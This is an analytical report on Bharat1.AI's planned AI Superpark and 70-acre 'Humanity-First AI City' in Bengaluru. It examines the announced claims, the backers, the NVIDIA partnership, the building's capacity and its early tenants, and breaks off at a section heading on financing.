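# Bharat1.AI's planned Humanity AI City in Bengaluru

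## What Bharat1.AI announced in February 2026

Bharat1.AI is a company in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry, that plans to build a district where AI software and robots would work among people while developers test them. Umakant Soni, Subhashis Banerjee and Sireesh Kupendra founded it early in 2026. They call the district a "Humanity-First AI City". They plan to build an office and laboratory campus first, the B1 AI Superpark, and then the AI City itself, on 70 acres (about 28 hectares) with room for 25,000 people.

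Bharat1.AI announced the plan on Tuesday, 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a five-day meeting of governments and AI companies. More than 20 heads of state and 500 AI executives, researchers and other leading figures were due to attend, according to IANS's *Bharat1.AI to establish first-ever ‘humanity centric AI City’ in Bengaluru*. It was the first such summit in the Global South. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in PMINDIA's *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally* that his government chose impact as the theme because it wanted fair outcomes as well as innovation.

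### The statement of 17 February

IT Voice's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Plan to Build the World’s First Humanity centric AI City* contains the company's full statement, and SMEStreet's *India AI Impact Summit* has matching text. Bharat1.AI promised that by the end of 2026 the Superpark, a campus of 500,000 sq ft (about 46,000 square metres) in Sarjapura, Bengaluru, would have ready-to-use space for more than 10,000 researchers and "AI innovators" from startups, universities, laboratories and large companies. It also promised that the project would grow beyond the campus over 36 months, ending in February 2029, into an "AI City testbed" where Indian and foreign organisations could test and deploy AI systems in urban conditions. Soni told Deccan Herald during the summit that by 2029 each person could be working with several AI agents and robots at once.

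The promise for 2026 could refer to the campus's capacity or to the number of people actually there. The company wrote of "space for hosting" 10,000 people, which it could provide with enough desks. IANS reported that the campus would be hosting over 10,000 people by the end of the year, which would be much harder to achieve. In Deccan Herald, Soni gave a slightly lower initial figure of close to 10,000 researchers, rising to 25,000 later.

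### What the terms mean

Much of the statement uses terms from AI research. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training builds the model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's internal values, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular task by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

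Bharat1.AI describes the Superpark as a place for all three activities, though their needs differ widely. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, while many fine-tuning jobs fit on one machine. PIB, the Indian government's press office, divides the technology behind AI into five layers: applications, data, computing power, networks and energy. The company's February announcements gave technical figures for networks (connections of up to 400 gigabits per second to the large AI clouds) and data (nearly one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, a year from the later district), but none for computing power or energy.

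An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools such as a browser or an email account. Soni gave Deccan Herald the example of a journalist's agent that conducts preliminary interviews and picks out the interesting points. "Physical AI" senses and acts in the material world, as a robot or a self-driving vehicle does. A world model is an AI model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A delivery robot at a crossing could use one to estimate where an approaching scooter will be in two seconds, and what the rider will do if the robot moves first.

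The company's phrase "universal basic intelligence" means giving everyone access to agents that multiply their abilities. Entrepreneur India's *TIS 2026* (2026) reported that Soni explained the idea in a keynote at a technology conference. He imagined people building personal agents that make them 1.5 or 2 times as effective, and compared the change to the arrival of farm machinery, after which physical strength lost its special value.

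Under the company's plan, the Superpark's occupants would test universal basic intelligence under controlled conditions, build open world models of a whole city from several kinds of data, and develop checks for agents and robots to pass before wide use. The company added that it would "strive to look at" tying agents to Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, which is based on a 12-digit number and biometrics. Soni explained in his keynote that when an agent acts for someone, other people need a way to know whose agent it is. The statement's cautious wording suggests that the Aadhaar link is a research interest, and the company did not claim to have permission for it.

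### Why the company wants a city

Bharat1.AI accepts that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are remarkably good at language and computer code. But the company believes that data gathered in fragments from the internet is unlikely to be enough to build the next generation of agents and robots on, and that they will need data from the real world. Written instructions for pouring tea, for example, don't record the pot's weight, the pressure of the grip or the moment when the hand begins to tilt.

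In the keynote, Soni argued more bluntly that language models are "not foundational at all", because they do brilliantly at some tasks and fail at others. He contrasted them with the human brain, telling a story about an astronaut whose brain adapted to weightlessness within seven days. By his figures, the brain runs on 20 watts, while machines need 20 megawatts, a million times as much, for equivalent work. He concluded that it makes sense for now to combine people with uneven machines rather than wait for an AI that can do everything. The "humanity" in the project's name refers to that combination.

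The other reason is safety. In a laboratory, developers can test a system only against situations they have thought of, but unexpected ones also arise on a street. Soni said that deploying AI systems widely without first checking them in complex, real surroundings is a risk "we cannot afford".

The argument about data is stronger for robots than for software agents. An agent that writes code or sorts email works with text, which language models were trained on, whereas a robot has to cope with friction, distance and weight. The argument about testing applies to both, since an agent with access to a bank account can do harm without a body. Even if both arguments are right, a new district may not be necessary, because companies can also collect sensor data and run trials on existing streets and in existing factories.

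In the keynote, Soni described a "living lab" with 25,000 people, an equal number of AI agents and thousands of robots on the same 70 acres, and said it could become "like a CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets researchers from many countries use machines that no single university could afford. The comparison holds only if the district produces data that outside researchers want and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. In the company's statement, Prashanth Prakash, a founding partner of the venture capital firm Accel, predicted that breakthroughs in world models would come from city-scale test environments. The company published no experimental result to support his prediction.

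### The NVIDIA announcement and the two phases

The statement of 17 February did not include the AI City's acreage or floor area. Those figures were reported around 24 February, with news of a partnership with NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI. Entrepreneur India's *Bharat1 AI City to Set Up AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026) reported that NVIDIA would provide computing software, infrastructure and technical expertise, and that startups in the Superpark would have access to Inception, NVIDIA's support programme for young companies. It also described a district with around 4 million sq ft of commercial research and development space for more than 25,000 researchers and engineers. The Hans India's *Nvidia Teams Up with Bharat1 to Launch Massive AI Superpark in Bengaluru* and Firstpost's *Nvidia partners Bharat1 AI to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026)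 gave the area as 70 acres.

| | B1 AI Superpark | AI City |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500,000 sq ft | 70 acres, about 4 million sq ft |
| People | More than 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Purpose | Offices, laboratories and controlled tests | Tests of agents and robots in urban conditions |
| Date | End of 2026 | Testbed by about February 2029; no date for the full floor space |

The 36-month deadline applies only to the testbed. The Hans India wrote that the district would reach nearly 4 million sq ft "over time", and the company gave no year for reaching that size or the 25,000 people. The company could therefore meet the deadline in February 2029 with a working testbed and most of the district unbuilt.

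The two columns probably overlap as well. Soni described one population growing from about 10,000 to 25,000, and Entrepreneur India treated the Superpark as the first phase of the district, so the larger figures may already include the smaller ones. All the floor space in the February descriptions is commercial, with no mention of homes, so "city" seems to mean a very large workplace.

### Where the reports differ

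Several outlets combined the two phases. The 70 acres and the 25,000 people belong to the later phase, but Firstpost opened its article by describing a 500,000 sq ft Superpark that aims to host 25,000 researchers, which would leave 20 sq ft for each of them. TelecomLive's *AI superpark in Bengaluru to generate data for world models* placed the park "in a 70-acre campus".

The press also disagreed about whose project it is. The Hans India and Firstpost wrote that NVIDIA had made the announcement, and Firstpost said NVIDIA was launching its first Superpark. Entrepreneur India attributed the announcement to B1 AI City, another name Bharat1.AI uses for the district. The same article quotes Tobias Halloran, who directs NVIDIA's work with startups and venture capital across a region that includes India. He praised Indian startups and described the help NVIDIA offers founders, but did not mention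 the 70 acres. His remarks are consistent with NVIDIA supporting the district's tenants and do not indicate that it is the developer.

Reports conflict on whether the campus was already open. Republic World's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Humanity‑First AI City at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) expected it to open by the end of the year. A week later The Hans India called it "already constructed and operational", while Entrepreneur India still wrote of plans to launch it. Most likely, the building already stood and the AI campus inside it was new. The company's year-end date was for the space for 10,000 people, and Republic World seems to have mistaken it for an opening date. A later article, clickerchoice's *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* (2026), supports this explanation. The article, a blog copy of a piece by the Indian business outlet Inc42, reports that startups have been working in the Superpark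 since February and that the Superpark is inside RGA Techpark, a property of Kupendra's family firm. It also quotes Banerjee, who in April still spoke of launching the 70-acre city "in future".

That article puts the technology park in Whitefield, in the east of Bengaluru, while the company's statement puts it in Sarjapura. Property listings support the company's location. Address Advisors' *RGA Tech Park* gives an address on Sarjapur Main Road in Carmelaram. RentMyStay's *RGA Tech Park Business-Center* gives the same neighbourhood and postcode, and treats Whitefield as a separate area with good connections to it. These listings put the park on Sarjapur Road, not in the town of Sarjapura, which is farther out. They establish the location of the Superpark only. For the AI City, Entrepreneur India gave no location more exact than "the heart of Bengaluru's technology corridor".

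The claims to be first are harder to check. The phrase "world's first" appears in the headline of the company's statement but not in its text, and it applies to a "humanity centric" AI city, a category that the company invented and did not define. Republic World repeated the phrase, and IANS changed it to "first-ever". The NVIDIA news came with a different claim, that the project is the largest innovation campus in India devoted only to AI. That claim can be measured, but Entrepreneur India printed it without a comparison. Other Indian cities, including Lucknow and Kochi, are preparing their own AI districts.

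Judging the project requires knowing who is behind it, what each backer has committed, how many people work in the first building, and how the company would pay for 70 acres and build on them. The technical promises also raise questions about where tenants would train their models, whether 25,000 people and their machines could produce an exabyte of data a year, and whether anyone could safely test agents and robots among those people. Another question is how much the plan would matter beside the $200 billion that India hopes to attract in data centre investment.

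## Check who is behind the project and what each has committed

About 15 people and organisations appear in the announcements and press reports as backers of the project, and their stakes differ widely. One way to sort them is by what each would lose if the project failed. An owner would lose the value of their shares, a landlord would have empty floors, and an investor would lose money. A company that supplies services might lose a customer, and a university team might lose some months of work. Someone who has only praised the plan would lose very little.

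The evidence also depends on the backer's role. Owners appear in a shareholder register and landlords in a lease, while a firm commitment of money usually comes with a sum and a name. For example, in the week of Bharat1.AI's announcement, Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026) reported that the investment company Blackstone was leading a $600 million equity investment in Neysa. Neysa is an Indian company that rents out GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Fortune named four other investors and reported that the money would help install more than 20,000 GPUs. Neysa is also one of Bharat1.AI's partners, but the $600 million is for Neysa's own business.

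The table applies the same test to every name.

| Name | Kind of backing | Reported contribution | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umakant Soni, Subhashis Banerjee | Ownership | Co-founders; Soni is chief executive (IT Voice) | Shareholdings, money put in |
| Sireesh Kupendra | Ownership | Co-founder and director of RGA Infra (clickerchoice) | Shareholding, money put in |
| RGA Infra | Building | Space in the group's technology park (clickerchoice) | Rent, length of lease, any shareholding |
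| NVIDIA | Services | Software, expertise, startup programmes (Entrepreneur India) | Amount of computing, duration |
| Neysa | Services | Partner that rents out GPUs (clickerchoice) | Capacity, price |
| Lightstorm | Services | Partner that connects sites to cloud providers (clickerchoice) | Contract terms |
| Airawat Research Foundation and Wadhwani School (both IIT Kanpur), SPARC (IISc), BITS Pilani, IIT Ropar, iSPIRT | Research collaboration | "Early foundational research partners" (IT Voice) | Agreements, projects, budgets |
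| IAIRO | Research collaboration | Partner, in a list from April (clickerchoice) | Agreement, projects, budget |
| Prashanth Prakash of Accel | Praise | A supportive quotation (IT Voice) | Any investment |

Nobody in the table has publicly committed a stated sum of money. A Bharat1.AI spokesperson said in clickerchoice that a significant investment had already gone into the Superpark, but gave no figure. The article also repeats press reports of $650 million for the AI City without naming an investor. Banerjee told Entrepreneur India that "we are building and funding AI startups", but gave no amount and named no fund.

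No ministry or state department is on the list either, although several of the research partners are public institutions. The company found an audience at the government's AI summit, but there is no report of it receiving public money.

### The founders

Soni has spent most of his career founding and investing in AI startups. According to the Sweden India Business Council's *Umakant Soni*, he founded Vimagino in 2009–10 to make chatbots for sales and customer support. He later co-founded pi Ventures with Manish Singhal. Its $32 million fund backed companies such as Sigtuple (AI for pathology), Niramai (early detection of breast cancer) and Wysa (chatbots for mental wellbeing). He has also advised Indian government bodies on AI, and the government nominated him as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

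Banerjee and Soni first launched AI Foundry, a venture studio, which starts companies itself instead of only investing in other people's. Their next venture was ARTPARK, a non-profit centre for AI and robotics startups in Bengaluru. This experience is useful for choosing startups and introducing them to investors, but it doesn't include a construction project. Kupendra's role in the company is to provide that construction experience.

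Several other people and institutions involved in the project have links to Soni's past. He studied at IIT Kanpur, which hosts two of the six research partners the company named in February, and he set up ARTPARK with IISc, which hosts another of the six. One of the first startups in the Superpark was NeuroDX, a brain-mapping startup whose chief technology officer, Sandeep Singh, said he and Soni had co-founded Vimagino. Cooperation is more likely to be real when the people involved have worked together before. But if a partner joins because of an old friendship, its decision is weaker evidence of how outsiders see the project.

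### What ARTPARK had delivered by 2026

ARTPARK (the AI and Robotics Technology Park) is the closest thing to a precedent in the founders' record. They set it up with IISc in 2020 as a not-for-profit company to turn university research into startups. The national Department of Science and Technology and the state of Karnataka backed it with about $32 million. This money was separate from the pi Ventures fund, which happened to be the same size.

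In April 2026, clickerchoice reported that ARTPARK was supporting close to 20 startups. Six months later, Aishwarya Lakshmi T reported in *Karnataka plans next phase of AI, robotics and deep-tech expansion* that ARTPARK had incubated 36 companies and had another 18 in the pipeline. The figures are probably compatible, since the 20 seems to count companies receiving support at the time and the 36 counts all those incubated since ARTPARK started.

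The incubated companies had a combined valuation of more than Rs 1,700 crore, or roughly $190 million at 90 rupees to the dollar. That averages about $5 million for each of the 36 companies, though one or two successful firms could account for most of the total. A startup's valuation usually reflects the price investors last paid for its shares, which can be far from what the business earns. ARTPARK's team supplied the numbers to Karnataka's technology minister, Priyank Kharge, whose office released them. The published figures don't include revenue, jobs or how many of the 36 firms are still in business.

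Public funders have kept supporting ARTPARK. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reported that Karnataka alone had given it more than Rs 62 crore (about $7 million). The national government also chose it as one of five organisations for a new research programme, with an allocation of Rs 500 crore (about $55 million). Her report doesn't make clear whether that whole sum is for ARTPARK, and the allocated money may not have been paid out yet. The Department of Science and Technology runs 23 such hubs across India, and the minister's office said ARTPARK ranks among the top two.

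Soni and Banerjee can take credit for starting ARTPARK, which still attracted public money six years later. How much of its later growth is their work is less clear, because the October article doesn't mention either of them and the accounts of Bharat1.AI don't include how long they ran it. ARTPARK's funding is also much smaller than what the AI City would need. The reported $650 million is about 20 times what ARTPARK started with.

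ARTPARK may become a competitor. Its expansion plans include BRAINZ (the Bengaluru Robotics and AI Innovation Zone), more shared laboratories and more prototyping capacity. A robotics startup looking for a base in the city could then choose between the Superpark and a publicly funded alternative.

### RGA and its building

Kupendra's family firm, RGA Infra, oversees more than 10 million sq ft of property across India, according to clickerchoice. The credit rating agency ICRA has examined part of the group, and no other part of the three founders' experience has had as close an outside check. ICRA's *RGA Software Systems Private Limited* (2023) reports that the company had completed six office projects in Bengaluru since 2000, with tenants such as Accenture and Intuit. The projects total about 3.6 million sq ft, slightly less than the 4 million sq ft planned for the AI City. ICRA's *RGA Software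 Parks LLP* (2026), on the group firm that now operates those offices, credits the group with a "strong execution track record" in property.

The description "family-owned" may be too simple. Infyner's *Rga Software Systems Private Limited* (2026), an automated company profile, lists directors named Agarwal and Goel alongside Kupendra, so people outside the family may be involved in at least one of the group's companies. The profile is weak evidence because it gives all five directors the same identification number and lists Kupendra both as a current director and as having left the board in September 2024.

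RGA's commitment to Bharat1.AI is less clear than its building record, because neither company has published the terms on which the Superpark occupies its space. If Bharat1.AI pays ordinary rent and sublets the space to startups, it carries the risk of empty desks and RGA is simply its landlord. If RGA contributed the space in return for shares, or takes part of the income, it shares that risk, which would be a much stronger sign of confidence. Bharat1.AI is not among the group firms in which ICRA says RGA Software Parks has invested, though another RGA company or Kupendra himself could hold shares. Indian companies file shareholder details with the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, so Bharat1.AI's first annual return should show who owns it.

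Even if RGA has contributed the space, it probably isn't risking much on the first phase. Address Advisors markets furnished floors in the same park to ordinary technology companies and small businesses, and RGA could offer the Superpark's floors to the same customers if Bharat1.AI closed. A 70-acre district built for robots and their developers would be harder to reuse, so RGA's willingness to pay for that would be stronger evidence of its confidence in the plan.

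### A non-profit and a property-backed company

ARTPARK and the Superpark face different financial pressures, though they may look much alike to a startup. Singh of NeuroDX said ARTPARK "follows a similar idea in a non-profit form". A not-for-profit company in India must use any surplus for its purpose, and ARTPARK's grants let it pay for laboratories and prototypes that may never earn anything. When such work fails, taxpayers bear the cost, and the government can ask what the money achieved.

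Bharat1.AI has to cover its costs from rent, fees or its investors' money, and its owners can keep any profit. Two advantages are that the company had a finished building from the start and doesn't depend on the next state budget. But somebody loses income on every empty desk, so it is tempting to admit a bank's software team that pays on time over a robotics startup that might not. The company also has less duty to report its spending publicly. For example, it refused to give a figure for the Superpark.

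The difference matters most for the promise to build open world models of a city. Grants suit this work because collecting the data would be expensive and anyone could use an open model without paying. A property-backed company could still justify the expense if the models attracted tenants and higher rents covered the cost. Tenants could download the models anywhere, but they might pay extra to be near where the models are made if the building also provided robots, test space or early access to the data.

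### What NVIDIA provides

NVIDIA is the best-known name attached to the project, but its reported contribution is narrower than the headlines suggested. Entrepreneur India listed software, infrastructure, expertise, the Inception programme and access to the Inception VC Alliance, a network that introduces startups to venture capital firms. Neither that article nor Firstpost's reported that NVIDIA had bought shares in Bharat1.AI or donated GPUs, or that anyone had ordered chips.

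"Infrastructure" is the vaguest item on the list. It could mean machines in the building, time on computers elsewhere or advice on designing a computer room. According to clickerchoice, the Superpark would get its computing through partnerships "with NVIDIA and other startups", so other companies may supply some or all of the machines. Soni said in TelecomLive that the park has GPUs and robots, but the article gives no number or supplier. Even if the GPUs are NVIDIA's, Bharat1.AI or a tenant may have bought them.

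Inception is open to startups that have nothing to do with the Superpark. In October 2024, NVIDIA's *Start Local, Go Global* described it as a free programme with more than 2,000 Indian members. *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, by NVIDIA's Jay Puri, reported that the number had passed 4,000 by February 2026. Firstpost wrote that startups in the Superpark would be "eligible" for Inception, but most of them may have been eligible already. The partnership might still help them if NVIDIA's engineers visit the building or Superpark membership speeds up an application, but nobody has described such an arrangement.

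NVIDIA's own account of its work in India doesn't confirm the partnership. Writing during the February summit, Puri described the company's main projects there. The cloud company Yotta was building a service with over 20,000 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro was planning 30 megawatts of capacity in Chennai and 40 in Mumbai. Puri also named research bodies, software companies and five venture capital firms, but not Bharat1.AI. News of the partnership came out the following week, which partly explains the omission. The remarks by NVIDIA's Tobias Halloran in Entrepreneur India are better evidence that the company is taking part, but he promised no hardware.

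A large NVIDIA partnership doesn't necessarily mean that NVIDIA is paying. Voice&Data's *India strengthens AI sovereignty with major Nvidia partnerships* reported that Yotta planned to invest $2 billion in a cluster of AI computers. NVIDIA supplies the chips for that project. Bharat1.AI may also be a future NVIDIA customer as much as a beneficiary, especially if it later equips a whole district.

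Accel India, Prakash's firm, is one of the five venture firms that Puri named. It works with NVIDIA to find and fund Indian AI startups, so it has a reason to watch the Superpark's tenants and might invest in some of them. That money would go to the tenants, not to the campus or the AI City. Accel has not announced an investment in Bharat1.AI, so Prakash counts only as a supporter.

### The research partners

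Bharat1.AI named its six research partners in the February statement in IT Voice. The Airawat Research Foundation and the Wadhwani School of AI and Intelligent Systems are at IIT Kanpur, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (public engineering universities). SPARC is a centre for AI safety and privacy research at IISc. The others are IIT Ropar, the private university BITS Pilani and the think tank iSPIRT. The company wrote that the Superpark "will bring together" these institutions and that their researchers would work on robotics, self-driving systems, mobility and how people and machines interact.

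Republic World used firmer wording than the company, writing that Bharat1.AI "has partnered with" the institutions, which suggests that agreements were already in place. IANS repeated the company's phrase and attributed it. None of the six institutions is known to have published its own description of the partnership, though one may have posted a notice that attracted no attention. Until one does, the list shows whom Bharat1.AI expects to work with, and it is unclear how many researchers or projects the partners have assigned.

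In some cases the partner is only a small part of a larger institution. An agreement with SPARC would bind one research centre, not the whole of IISc, which has far more staff and equipment. IISc is in Bengaluru, but IIT Kanpur, IIT Ropar and the main campus of BITS Pilani are all in the north of India. Their researchers could contribute to software and data analysis remotely, but anyone testing robots in the building would have to move to Bengaluru, and somebody would need to budget for that.

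In April, clickerchoice listed a seventh partner, the Indian AI Research Organisation (IAIRO), alongside SPARC and iSPIRT. The list left out the two IITs and BITS Pilani, but the article presented it as only "some of the partners", so their absence doesn't mean they had withdrawn. IAIRO was very new, having launched on 30 January 2026, according to The Week's *India Signals Shift from AI Vision to Sovereign Execution with the launch* (2026). IBM (2026) describes it as a public–private research body headquartered in GIFT City, a business district in the western state of Gujarat.

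IAIRO has since made an agreement elsewhere that is much easier to check. Roy (2026), in *IIT Gandhinagar, IAIRO sign agreement to advance AI research and talent development*, reported that IAIRO and the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar, also in Gujarat, had signed a memorandum of understanding covering joint research projects, education and the training of specialists. Such memoranda often don't commit anyone to spending money, so this is a modest standard of proof. But both parties have signed a list of activities, and a reader can check a year later which took place. The equivalent for Bharat1.AI's research partners would be a signed agreement that names a project and the people who will work on it in the Superpark.

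## Count who is in the first building

Bharat1.AI's nearest-term promise is to have more than 10,000 researchers and innovators in the Superpark by the end of 2026. As of early December, the company is almost certain to miss that target if it means people working in the building. It will probably miss it even if the target means only having room for that many, because the building's reported capacity is lower.

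### How many people fit

If 10,000 people shared 500,000 sq ft, each would have 50 sq ft (4.6 square metres). Two months after the announcement, clickerchoice put the building's capacity at 7,000 to 8,000 people, or 62 to 71 sq ft each. The article gave no source for this estimate, though most of its details came from the company. If the estimate is right, the full building would hold 20 to 30% fewer people than the target.

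Fifty sq ft per person is tight. A desk 4 feet wide and 2 feet deep, with 3 feet of floor behind it for a chair, takes up 20 sq ft, leaving 30 sq ft for everything else. If lifts, stairs and walls used a quarter of the total floor area, 17.5 sq ft per person would remain for corridors, toilets, meeting rooms and a canteen. That might be enough for an office with rows of desks and few meeting rooms.

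A robotics laboratory would not fit at this density. One robot arm inside a safety fence 10 feet square takes up as much floor as two people. In *Nvidia and Bharat1 partnership to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru*, Anand described the campus as built for frontier AI research and dense computing, unlike a conventional office. But every laboratory or computer room leaves less space for desks, so the company can't fit 10,000 people in a research building of that kind. Its plan for the AI City allows 160 sq ft per person, more than three times the space per person in the first building.

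The company may have chosen 10,000 before anyone drew up a floor plan. It may also have expected that members would not all come in on the same day. If 10,000 people each came in four days out of five, about 8,000 would be there on an average day, which matches the top of the reported range. Deccan Herald reported Soni's later figure of 25,000 as a global one, so the company might eventually count people who work elsewhere. A claim of 10,000 members in January would therefore need a second figure for how many of them use the building.

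### How many had moved in by April

More than 25 startups had worked in the Superpark between its launch in February and the clickerchoice article in April. According to the article, the number was expected to pass 60 "in the next few months". The article gave no headcount, but the number of startups is enough to estimate one.

The table shows the average startup size needed to reach the target or fill the building, and the total number of people if startups averaged 20 each. That average is an assumption, and probably a high one for young companies. The last row assumes that startups kept arriving at the early pace of about 12 a month until the end of December.

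| Startups | Average size needed for 10,000 people | Average size needed to fill the building | People present at 20 per startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (April) | 400 | 280–320 | 500 |
| 60 (expected within months) | 167 | 117–133 | 1,200 |
| 130 (early pace kept up all year) | 77 | 54–62 | 2,600 |

A company with 400 employees is hardly a startup. If startups averaged 20 people each, the Superpark would need 500 of them to reach 10,000 people, and in April it had about 25. Even with an average of 40, the building would have only 2,400 people once 60 startups had arrived.

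Bharat1.AI does not appear to have published a tenant list, a headcount or news of any event at the Superpark between May and early December 2026. The Superpark may have passed 60 startups in that time without anyone reporting it. The April figures also come from a single article, which got its information about the Superpark from the company and its tenants. The blog copy of that article isn't labelled as paid content, but automatic copying can remove such a label.

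For a new campus, 25 startups in about two months is a respectable start. According to IIT Kanpur's *Technopark Report 2025 26*, its technology park has 53 members in half the Superpark's floor area, or one for every 4,700 sq ft. At the same ratio, the Superpark would have 106. With the 60 startups expected later in the year, it would have one for every 8,300 sq ft, so it would still be emptier than the Kanpur park unless some of its tenants were much larger. The comparison is loose because some of the Kanpur park's members may not rent space there.

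### Which tenants could fill the rest

Startups alone won't fill the building soon. If 60 startups brought 1,200 people in total, larger organisations would have to bring another 5,800 to 6,800, or roughly 12 to 14 teams of 500.

Universities are unlikely to supply so many. Even if each of the six research partners sent 50 people to Bengaluru, they would add only 300. Large companies, which Bharat1.AI has included in its plans from the start, could supply people much faster. The clickerchoice article gives banks as an example, but neither it nor the February statement in SMEStreet names a large company that has taken space. The most promising candidates are the engineering offices that multinational companies run in Bengaluru, some of which employ thousands of people. A lease with one of them could bring in more people than all 60 startups.

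Such a lease would raise the question of who counts as an "AI researcher" or "AI innovator", terms that Bharat1.AI has not defined. If a bank moved 500 programmers into the building, of whom 30 worked on AI, Bharat1.AI could report 500 more people while the amount of AI research barely changed. RGA Infra, the landlord's group, could create a similar problem without any new lease, since ordinary technology companies rent floors in the same park. Their employees should count only if the companies have joined the Superpark.

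The tenants' reasons for being there depend on who their neighbours are. Sandeep Singh of NeuroDX told clickerchoice that few people in India work on foundational AI, so bringing them together helps them learn from one another faster. He added that it makes hiring easier, because job seekers and investors know where to look. A building with 1,000 people working on foundational AI might provide those benefits better than one with 8,000 people, most of them doing routine software work.

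The founders have also set a goal that doesn't depend on headcount. Many Indian founders move to the United States for capital and customers, and Bharat1.AI hopes to change that. Banerjee said keeping even 10% of such companies in India would be a strong foundation. He told Entrepreneur India that startups in Bengaluru have trouble getting computing power, introductions to global corporations and patient investors who understand their work. The Superpark could meet this goal with a few hundred people in it, if some of their companies would otherwise have left. But Bharat1.AI would have to prove that those companies had planned to leave, which is harder than proving attendance.

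### How a startup gets in

A steering committee reviews startups' applications for offices in the Superpark. According to clickerchoice, entry is largely by invitation, though the process "remains fairly open", and the committee favours deeptech companies, whose products rest on new science or engineering. Membership has several tiers. Applicants can enter through a formal selection process or a buildathon, where teams build a working prototype in a short time.

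Bharat1.AI launched the first of these, the Build for Humanity Buildathon, in April 2026, inviting developers, researchers and startups to work on what it considers the most critical problems in AI. The number of entrants, the winners and whether any of them moved in are unknown. The committee's members and criteria, the fees and what each tier includes are also unknown. If the lowest tier offers events and introductions without a desk, membership could grow quickly even if the floors stayed empty.

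The committee would find it hard to select startups carefully and still meet the 2026 target. To admit 500 between mid-February and the end of December, it would have had to approve 11 a week, which would have left time for little more than checking that each applicant was a real company. It seems to have admitted about three a week up to April, slowly enough that it could have looked at each one properly. If the committee is as selective as the company suggests, the slow pace is a good sign for the quality of the tenants.

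### NeuroDX: an established company moves in

NeuroDX is the best-documented resident, but the Superpark contributed little or nothing to its best-known product. The company, legally named Intellihealth, wants to detect disorders such as epilepsy, dementia and depression early and cheaply. Its MANAS-1 model analyses electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

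NeuroDX started developing MANAS-1 before the Superpark opened. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the government chose NeuroDX as one of twelve organisations to build AI models under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. The mission also supplied computing power for MANAS-1, according to The Indian Practitioner's *MANAS 1*. NeuroDX announced the finished model on 17 February 2026, the same day Bharat1.AI announced the Superpark. Rediff's *NeuroDx AI Brain Model Manas-1 Decodes Brain Activity* reported that the company had by then submitted the model to the government for evaluation and expected to receive funding on approval.

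MANAS-1 has 400 million parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. *MANAS-1-small-40M* (2026), an entry for a smaller version in AIKosh, the government's model library, describes the training data as 60,000 hours of EEG recordings, or nearly seven years of continuous signal. The model was trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Nobody needs to label the recordings by hand, so developers can use far more of them. They can then fine-tune the model, for example to find signs of epilepsy.

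The published results are good, though weaker than the announcements suggest. On the model's page, NeuroDX claims state-of-the-art performance for MANAS-1 and compares it with three other EEG models on seven datasets. MANAS-1 came first on three and second on the other four. The datasets are for brain-computer interfaces, where a typical task is to work out which hand a person is imagining moving, so the results are little evidence of how well the model can diagnose disorders. The company's founder, Siddharth Panwar, also claimed over 95% accuracy in identifying biomarkers of epilepsy and other disorders, but Rediff did not report which patients or recordings that figure came from.

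A successor, MANAS-2, could be the first notable research to come out of the Superpark. *PhyMind* (2026), a November paper on a rival method for EEG models, cites a September paper on MANAS-2 by eight authors, including Panwar and Singh. The September date fits work done after the move, but it doesn't show where the team worked or whose computers it used. NeuroDX could have trained the model on government machines from any office with an internet connection.

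MANAS-2 shows that the company kept producing research. In February Panwar planned to enlarge MANAS-1 to 2 billion parameters within a few months, but the released MANAS-2 that *PhyMind* tested has only 93 million. After fine-tuning on four tasks, it still had the highest average score of the eight models compared, 66.8 against 65.4 for the runner-up. It did best on mental arithmetic, imagined movement and sleep stages, and worst of all on recognising dementia, one of the disorders NeuroDX most wants to detect. The dementia test used recordings from only 18 people, so that result could easily be due to chance.

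NeuroDX's arrival shows that the Superpark can attract a serious AI company, though Singh's old partnership with Soni probably helped. Crediting the building with any of the research would require knowing what NeuroDX could do there that it couldn't do before, such as hire a specialist its staff met there or find a hospital willing to share recordings.

### Nuspark: a company that began there

Nuspark, an early-stage energy startup, better shows what the Superpark itself might add. Its founders, Akanksha Kumar and Rahul Kulshreshth, met there while launching the company, and clickerchoice reported that Bharat1.AI incubated it. Kumar said the network had brought them mentors, customers and investors. If so, they gained them within about two months of the building's launch.

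Kumar's account is the only evidence for these benefits. She did not name a customer or an investor, and the article does not describe a product. She hopes to sell to Bharat1.AI by handling the AI City's energy needs. That would be a natural first contract for a young energy company, but it depends on the district being built. It would also be weak evidence of demand, because Bharat1.AI incubated her company. A contract with an unrelated factory or office park would be much more convincing.

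### What would settle the count

Leases are the best evidence for large tenants. Indian law generally requires the parties to register a lease of more than a year, so a company that took several floors would probably leave a public record with its name, the area and the rent. Startups that rent desks by the month would not appear in these records, but Bharat1.AI could publish a list of them with the number of desks each one pays for.

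The company can easily measure attendance if people enter with electronic badges. The useful figure is the average number of different people who come in on a working day, over a month or more. The number of badges issued would be misleading because it would include visitors, buildathon teams and people who have since left. A single day's count could also mislead if the company chose the day of a conference.

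Scientific papers usually state where their authors work, so a few that gave the Superpark as an address would help show that AI research is happening there, which leases and attendance would not. A paper written jointly by researchers from two tenants would be especially helpful. For startups, the equivalent would be a company that formed in the building, raised money from investors unconnected to Bharat1.AI and was still working there a year later.

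## Work out how the 70-acre district would be paid for and built

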